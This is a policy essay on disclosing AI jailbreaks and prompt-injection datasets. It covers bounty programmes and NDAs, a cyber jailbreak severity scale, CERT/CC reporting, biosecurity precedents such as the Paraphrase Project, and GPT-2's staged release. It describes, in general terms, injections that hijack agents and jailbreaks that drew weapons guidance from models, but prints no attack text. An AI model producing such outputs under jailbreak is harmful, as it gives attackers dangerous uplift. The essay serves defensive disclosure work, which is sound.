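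They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had.

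The NDAs are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the agreement. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to tell the others after reporting it to one. A team that plans to publish a paper should not submit its attacks to such a programme, because the developer could then block the paper entirely.

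Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers under a non-disclosure agreement. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers.

| Channel | What researchers can report | Main terms |
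|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks excluded, with occasional exceptions |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Application and NDA, up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for weapons questions | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, no NDA, no payment |
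| Google's in-product reporting | Individual bad responses | No acknowledgement and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with its models | No published commitment to reply |

According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections, and Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. The Larkfield team is therefore in a better position than most people who have jailbreaks to report.

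Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely to a developer. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's main bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. However, it isn't clear that Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days applies to reports outside the bounty.

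An email address for safety reports may not be much use. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted screenshots showing that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, but it clearly deserved an answer.

The changes since August seem to have done little for people who report jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes much larger rewards for security flaws in OpenAI's software but no change for jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) had doubled the biology bounty's reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that jailbreaks described in July still worked on Anthropic's chatbots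 and that the company wasn't answering emails. The researcher had worked on the jailbreaks with people from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which runs the CERT coordination centre (CERT/CC). If the complaint is accurate, even well-connected researchers can't count on a reply.

### Google's case against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks

Google says it does not use disclosure programmes because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers users to report bad responses from inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiments.

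Both sides are partly right. Nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks in general, but a developer that learns of a particular strategy can make it much less useful to people who copy it from the internet. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise a complete fix within 90 days, but developers still have good reason to collect the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's products and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak works. A team with 3,000 attacks would have to report its own conversations one at a time.

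### What researchers risk legally

Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful output, so a researcher who tests for jailbreaks may break the terms of their account. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic's main bounty policy contains one, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so the safe harbour may not protect someone who reports one. A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors, or other people whose data the researcher accesses.

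Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, and state legislators haven't provided that protection. Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten frontier AI bills, four of them already law, from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. None makes researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Connecticut's law comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as access without permission, which excludes authorised testing. But it doesn't stop a developer from treating the tester as someone misusing the model.

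Disclose.io expects the harm to researchers to be indirect. It infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. It adds that developers were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The review focuses on people who use AI models to test other systems. It covers people who attack the models themselves in less detail, although the bills don't give them a safe harbour either.

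The Larkfield team can reduce its legal risk by testing only on its own accounts, using invented emails, and stopping once it has shown that an injection works. It should ask its university's lawyers about the four companies' terms before it sends any reports, because each report is also a signed admission of what the team did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may avoid acknowledging a jailbreak because a written record could help someone sue it later. This is plausible, but a developer may also fail to reply because nobody checks the inbox for reports.

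### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

Even when a developer replies, it may disagree with the researcher about how much the attack matters. In one such dispute, in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. Anthropic called the finding a potential jailbreak that was narrow, not universal.

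After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and opened its cyber jailbreak programme. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as Quartz (2026) reports. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
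- Breadth is how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

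Anthropic designed the scale for single jailbreaks, but under it, publishing a dataset can raise the severity of every jailbreak in the dataset that still works and provides some capability gain. This is because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score.

The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, so the Larkfield team can't use it directly. The team could still use the scale's four questions when it tells the companies which strategies to deal with first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want experts outside the companies to be able to hear appeals, because a developer has a commercial reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. The draft's ban on lowering a level does little to prevent this, since a developer can give low scores to begin with.

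### One report for many developers

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little in common among them. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI is designed to let a researcher write one report and send it to every organisation concerned. Six questions are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30. The researcher chooses the recipients and can also download the report and send it privately. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

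FLARE-AI's most useful link is probably the one to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report that arrives through FLARE-AI and, where they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the standard public catalogue and publish a notice. The notice can reach the small developers and users of open-weight models that no research team could list.

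Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can also exchange information about jailbreaks with each other under an agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Until they do, a team shouldn't assume that telling one member will alert the others.

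Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, grade the reports on a common scale and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that the developers provide. It would also release figures on how quickly each company fixes its models.

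For attack datasets, the most valuable part of the proposal is that the clearinghouse could host shared data for training detectors. The Larkfield team could then hand over its 20,000 injections once and let the clearinghouse decide which companies receive them. But a central store of working attacks would be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports. The clearinghouse would need to keep copies to do its job, so its security would matter far more.

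### What to send and how long to wait

The Larkfield team's first message to each company should be short. It should describe the strategies that worked on that company's assistant, with success rates, versions and one or two examples of each, and offer the rest by a secure route once a named person replies. The team shouldn't send one company the attacks that work on another's product, at least until both have had time to respond. (A team with sexual images of children, real or synthetic, must not send them at all, because even possessing them can be a crime. It should ask the authorities what to do.)

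The message should also give the planned publication date. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this to set priorities, yet only CERT and Google ask for it on their forms. The team also has to be careful about the terms it accepts. In its main bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing until it confirms in writing. A team that agrees to this has no fixed deadline. It may do better to report by ordinary email and give up any payment.

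Like Project Zero, Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for software flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) dates the change to 2027 in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. But the Larkfield team is asking for improved detectors on four products, so 90 days seems fair if the team uses the time to check on progress.

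| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 26 | Send the first message to all four companies |
| February 2 | Write again to any company that has sent only an automated reply |
| February 9 | Ask CERT/CC and personal contacts to reach companies that are still silent |
| March 27 | Repeat the tests and send each company its results |
| April 26 | Publish the findings and a few hundred test examples |

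In March, the team should test each assistant on new injections as well as the reported ones. If an assistant now resists 95% of the original injections but only 40% of new ones that use the same strategies, the company has mostly learned to recognise the examples. A few more weeks of embargo might be worthwhile if the company is still working on defences against the strategies.

### When nobody answers

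Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they have often had to contact people they knew inside a company to get a finding noticed. Most research teams don't have such contacts, so their best next step is CERT/CC. If that fails too, the team should still publish its findings on April 26 and say that the company didn't respond, because otherwise a company could keep any weakness secret by ignoring its email.

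The team should hold back the injections that still work on that company's assistant for longer, because an attack would harm users who aren't responsible for the company's failure to respond. An extra 60 days, to June 25, would give those users time to react to the published warning and put pressure on the company. The team should then estimate uplift again and use the result to decide whether to publish the injections. A jailbreak that gives real help with chemical or biological weapons doesn't become safe to publish, however long the developer fails to respond. A team that can't get a response about such a jailbreak should take it to the government.

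## What biosecurity shows about withholding and controlled sharing

Biologists were debating whether to publish dangerous findings long before people began jailbreaking chatbots, and they favour restraint more than software researchers do. One reason is that an engineered virus that spread easily between people could kill millions. Another is that defences are slow. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, yet the public did not begin to receive them until 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Because human immunity can't be updated as quickly as software, a dangerous biological result published by mistake stays dangerous for much longer than most software flaws do.

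The scale of the harm also makes uplift hard to estimate. Suppose that publishing a paper adds one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is an average of 100 extra deaths a year, which is a lot for one paper, but no experiment could detect such a small change in risk. The Larkfield team can count how many volunteers succeed with and without its dataset, but virologists have to rely on judgement, and in 2011 they disagreed sharply.

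### The H5N1 papers

That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board, whose advice was not binding, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

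Supporters of the board thought the details would save time for anyone trying to start a pandemic. Many were at least as worried that more laboratories would repeat the work and let a virus escape by accident. They also doubted that publication would do much for public health, because few countries with infected poultry could analyse samples fast enough to act on the findings.

Their opponents replied that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the details to recognise dangerous changes, and that such a virus might arise naturally. Some added that it was too late for secrecy because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and many people had read the manuscripts.

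In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, made up mostly of flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, backing full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the benefits for monitoring were greater than they had first believed. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports implied. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the choice of speakers had favoured publication. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

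The board had originally wanted the full text to be available to scientists with a good reason to see it, but nobody worked out how. Someone would have had to hold the text, decide who qualified and stop those people from passing it on. Countries with outbreaks had supplied virus samples and expected to learn what researchers found in them. US export controls largely exempt research that is open to everyone, so a restricted paper might have needed licences to cross borders, and a freedom-of-information request might have forced the government to hand over its copy. The WHO meeting concluded that controlled distribution wasn't practical in the time available.

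The board had to choose between publishing everything and giving the details to nobody. Some members might have voted differently if a trusted organisation had been ready to hold the full text. Setting up such an organisation is much harder once two finished papers are waiting and journalists are asking about them.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, since few people have the skills to use the papers and a rare disaster may take decades to happen.

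### A toxin published without its sequence

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the available antitoxins did not seem to work well against this one. After discussions with several government agencies, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the finding without the toxin's genetic sequence. The sequence was to stay private until there was an effective treatment.

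This embargo looked sensible because it had a definite end and an antitoxin would protect people roughly as a patch protects software. But secrecy made the claim of danger hard to check. When other laboratories studied the bacteria, they found the toxin was largely a mixture of two known types. In 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

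Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the researchers believed in 2013, but they left that belief untested for too long. Giving the material to two or three expert laboratories at the start would have added very little risk and might have corrected the belief within months. Researchers who think an attack is too dangerous to publish should ask someone outside the team to check whether it is as dangerous as they think.

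### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is the biological case that most resembles a defensive attack dataset. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available protein-design software to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin, all on a computer. They asked two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check whether their screening would catch them. Nearly all the versions got through, Horvitz says in a Microsoft Research podcast.

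The researchers later extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The resulting dataset contained 76,080 sequences, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Four developers of screening software ran the sequences through their existing tools and then through patched versions. The existing tools' performance varied widely, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

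The 97% applies only to those more promising variants. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The same set of design tools produced all the variants, so the patched software might do worse against a different tool. The Larkfield team's plan to test its detector on its own generator's output has the same weakness.

Later work by the same researchers, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), is fairly reassuring. They report that the screening tools held up in a harder test, two of them after further upgrades. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce variants that both work and evade patched screening. But they say that better design software could eventually defeat this kind of screening.

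A filter that misses 3% of attacks would do little to protect a chatbot, because an attacker can try a thousand prompts in an afternoon. Someone ordering DNA has to pay for each attempt, give a name and address, and wait for delivery. If one customer placed 50 orders and each had a 97% chance of being flagged, the DNA company would expect about 48 alarms. But AIChE notes that screening is voluntary and that some companies sell benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

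### Who heard about the flaw, and when

Horvitz and Wittmann first told senior people at the two DNA makers and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes a White House biosecurity official holding their paper at the workshop and telling them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann took advice from Microsoft's security staff and copied the way emergency response teams handle serious software flaws.

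They also needed a rule for deciding whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who worked on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, saw little point in keeping the secret from people who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. His reasoning applies the idea of counterfactual possession to individuals.

| Date | What happened |
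|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann complete an internal report on the flaw |
| Within one or two weeks of the discovery | The major screening tools receive a first patch |
| July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA makers' trade body, learn of the flaw and how to get the patches |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preprint that leaves out many details |
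| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full study, with the most sensitive material under controlled access |

The first patch was quick, but it dealt mainly with altered ricin, and the team spent months checking that patches also worked for other proteins. But the team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the researchers wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it. Under Project Zero's 90-day policy, the details would have come out in January 2024.

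Nearly all the improvement in detection that the team reported came before anything was made public. Four software developers had the sequences, fixed their tools and passed the fixes on to DNA makers. Publication still let other scientists check the work and gave new developers of screening software something to test against. It also helped convince people that the problem was real. Tessa Alexanian, one of the researchers, said that biologists found the December 2024 preprint more persuasive than earlier warnings because it contained data. But a team that says it must publish its attacks to protect people should first ask whether giving them privately to a few companies would provide most of the protection.

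### How IBBIS controls access

The researchers asked governments, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to share as little as possible. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version as too vague to reproduce. The H5N1 researchers had faced a similar choice between saying too much and too little. This time, the team found a Geneva-based non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive material.

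IBBIS and the researchers sorted the sensitive material into three tiers by asking how much each would help someone who could already download the design software:

1. The altered sequences would save an attacker some work.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening caught would save quite a bit more.
3. The code that produced and tested the sequences might help most of all, because it was a complete and working system.

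Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that IBBIS can lift restrictions if the danger lessens, and that another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

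Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, told Microsoft Research that most people with a good reason should be able to get access. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they lack one, and anyone IBBIS turns down is given the reasons and can dispute them. These are good rules, but there seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long decisions take, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the scheme is as open as its designers intended.

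The scheme solves only part of the problem that the H5N1 advisory board could not solve. The people who most need the Paraphrase data are developers of screening software and a fairly small number of researchers, and the screening tools were already patched. Flu laboratories around the world would have wanted the H5N1 details. Some would have wanted them urgently and were in countries that might not trust a committee chosen by Americans or Europeans. Still, Wittmann and colleagues used the scheme again, depositing the data from their 2026 follow-up with IBBIS.

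Controlled sharing is also expensive. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation whose project closely matches this one. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every user and to pay lawyers to handle data agreements and export controls. Few university teams have a company willing to fund that work indefinitely.

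### Five levels for biological data

IBBIS took charge of the Paraphrase data after the researchers created it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) want scientists to decide who can have access to data before they collect it. They worry that AI models that learn from biological data, much as chatbots learn from text, might one day help to design more dangerous viruses.

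Some developers already leave data on certain viruses out of training, which makes their models worse at tasks involving those viruses. But when a group including some of the same authors trained one such model further on the missing kind of data, its performance improved. Leaving data out therefore achieves less if someone else can find them online and add them. Jassi Pannu, another of the authors, makes this case in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. She wants legitimate researchers to have access, but not through anonymous downloads.

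The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with tighter controls at each step.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The great majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
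| BDL-2 | Data on traits that could matter in animal pandemics | Confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. The data would stay there, and staff would check results before releasing them. British and American health researchers already study patient records this way, though they don't train large AI models in these systems. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy records, which would alert the data's owners if someone opened them without a good reason.

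The rules would cover only new data, because trying to recall files that people have already copied would be hopeless. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to specify exactly which data belong in each level, because past American rules asked scientists to make vague predictions about where their experiments might lead. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They note that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and that their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal.

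Bloomfield and colleagues based the levels on the assumption that the greatest danger will come from data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. If models can learn enough from plain genetic sequences, which are far more common, the most tightly guarded data will matter less and the levels will need revising. Yassif, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says it is an open question how broad such controls would have to be.

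Bloomfield and colleagues say that more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed controls on data. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself, which is a stronger claim. Many scientists could support controls on data and still object to the framework's proposed levels.

### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

In early 2020 scientists shared data on the new coronavirus within days, and vaccine developers depended on it. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, points out that much of this early work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The framework restricts the kind of data that vaccine designers needed, including data on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies.

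In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues anticipated this objection. They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. They also propose keeping the restrictions narrow and having governments reassess them regularly.

The difficulty is that researchers may need access within days. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 10, 2020, when nobody knew how far it would spread, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on January 13. An exemption that began when WHO declared an international emergency would have taken effect 20 days after the genome was published, and one that began when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic would have taken effect after 61 days. Existing access schemes are also too slow. Biohub warns in its *Request for Research Access* form that reviews may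 take up to 30 days for scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences on its platform of biological AI models.

An automatic exemption would deal with much of this. Data on any newly discovered human disease could be open for the first 90 days, say, unless the board objected within 24 hours. A mistaken exemption would be permanent, because people will keep copies of whatever scientists publish in those 90 days. A mistaken restriction can be lifted, but people may die in the meantime. During an outbreak of a new disease, a mistaken restriction seems worse, because the virus is already spreading and many laboratories will soon have samples of it. Approving trusted vaccine developers and public-health laboratories in advance would also help, so that they never had to wait for a committee.

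### NTI's framework for AI tools

Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI covers AI models for biology rather than the data used to train them. They interviewed people behind six existing or planned access schemes and 15 other experts. Their main idea is that a model's risk depends on how people access it as well as on what it can do.

Carter and Butchello recommend less demanding checks for people who use a model through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model on the owner's computers, than for people who download the complete model. API users cannot remove the model's safeguards or pass it on, as downloaders can, and the owner can watch for suspicious requests.

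| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

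If access only requires users to be identifiable, the owner might check an email address and an institution. If users also need a reason for access, they could have to show identity documents or take a video call, and give evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If access is for a specific project, the owner would look at plans or funding documents and perhaps contact a colleague. A tool moves up the levels if it could help someone cause serious harm, especially if its makers trained it on new experimental data or it works for many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the top two levels.

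These checks favour people at well-known institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have an equally good reason to use a model but fewer publications and a less familiar employer. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted people, not software, to make the decisions. Human review is fairer to unusual applicants but costs more, and small academic groups often have no staff for it. API access also helps with fairness, since users don't need powerful computers of their own. But some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts.

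The framework is voluntary and has no standard test for assigning a risk level. A developer who wants to publish a model can probably find a reason to place it in level 1 or 2. An outside reviewer would make this harder, as would a journal that asked developers to justify the level they chose.

### What carries over to attacks on software and AI models

Biology's best lesson for other fields is to judge each part of a dataset by what it adds to the information people can already get. IBBIS treats sequences with screening results as more sensitive than sequences alone. By the same logic, the Larkfield team's list of which injections worked on which assistant deserves more protection than the 20,000 texts without labels.

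Deciding early how to share results also makes sense for AI-generated attacks. The H5N1 researchers had finished their papers before anyone seriously discussed how to share them, and by then all the workable choices were bad. A team that plans to generate attacks can decide at the outset which parts it may have to restrict and who could hold them. It can also avoid creating material it doesn't need. If the Larkfield team can train a good detector without recording exactly how each successful injection worked on each product, it will have less to protect.

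Trusted research environments could work well for testing detectors. A team could keep its injections private, invite companies to submit detectors, and tell them how many attacks each detector caught. This would also stop companies from training their detectors on the test attacks.

However, most of biology's restrictions would be excessive for ordinary prompt injections and jailbreaks. The harm from any one attack is usually far smaller, and companies can respond within days. Secrecy also delays attackers less, because they can rebuild and test this material without a laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the habits of software security without checking that they fit, and the same caution applies to copying those of biology.

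Toxin sequences are in one respect safer to share than prompt injections, because a sequence can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the toxin, which gives DNA companies a chance to stop it. An attacker can use a published prompt injection just by putting it in an email, and the only safeguards may be whatever filters the email provider and the assistant already have. So a team can't justify publishing working injections by pointing out that IBBIS shares toxin sequences with approved researchers.

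Biological access schemes also assume a fairly small group of users who are easy to identify. The DNA makers' trade body has just over 40 members, whereas thousands of small companies build products on language models. Many good security researchers also work alone or under pseudonyms. If 1,000 people asked for the Larkfield team's data and each request took half an hour to check, one person would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work to check them all. A signed agreement like JailbreakQR's takes less work, but a team learns little about a person from a signature alone.

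For most attacks on AI models, a restriction should also have an end date. IBBIS may have to guard its sequences for decades, but the Larkfield team could test its injections every three months and release those that no longer work on any of the assistants it can find. Jailbreaks that get detailed help with a biological weapon are an exception, because the model's answers are still unsafe to publish after the developer patches the jailbreak.

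## Deciding whether to release the trained generator and the detector

A published attack dataset becomes less useful to attackers as companies learn to block the attacks in it. A generator stays useful for longer because it can write new ones. Of the Larkfield team's 20,000 prompt injections, 15% worked on at least one assistant. Even if the four companies responded to the team's warning by cutting that rate to 2% for new injections, someone with the generator could write another 20,000 and expect 400 to work. They could also use it against an assistant the team never tested, and train it further on whatever succeeded there.

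Defenders can also train models on new attacks from a generator. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, by training models to resist three attackers. The first was a language model told to write attacks, the second could also test its attacks before submitting them, and the third kept learning as its opponent improved. Models trained against the third attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to attacks they hadn't seen.

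All this matters only if the generator is much better than models that anyone can download. The Larkfield team could check by testing the generator and the open-weight model it was built from against an assistant that wasn't used in training. If 6% of the generator's injections succeed and 5% of the original model's do, publishing the weights would make little difference to attackers or defenders. If the figures are 15% and 1%, the training has made the generator much better at attacking, and the team has a difficult decision to make.

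### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019, when it announced the text generator GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the rest over the next nine months. A version's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights.

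| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that was right about 95% of the time |

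The sample outputs are the closest thing here to an attack dataset. They let anyone train a detector on text from the two largest versions months before those versions came out. This was important because detectors trained on a small version's text did worse on a large version's, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. With only the small models, defenders would have practised on an easier problem. OpenAI's simple detector, which used the frequencies of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time on the smallest version's text and 74% on the largest's, compared with 50% for guessing.

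A file of outputs contains only what a model wrote when its makers ran it. When Solaiman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews without changing the detection method, detection accuracy fell to 76%. Detector developers need the model's weights to produce altered versions like this and train against them.

OpenAI used the nine months partly to find out how dangerous the larger versions were. It gave four research organisations access, after long negotiations over the terms. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported that the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that extremists could train GPT-2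 to write propaganda for their cause.

OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It saw people discuss misuse but found no sign that they had acted on these ideas, and most seemed to understand little about the technology. This is weak evidence about more capable attackers, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, because states and organised criminals don't plan their operations on public forums. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, has continued to argue that governments should monitor the effects of AI more systematically, according to Willison (2024).

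By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, talked to other researchers and decided not to publish his version. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown graduates, published theirs that month after using an estimated $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Their paper *OpenGPT-2* points out that delaying a release only works if the model is hard to replicate.

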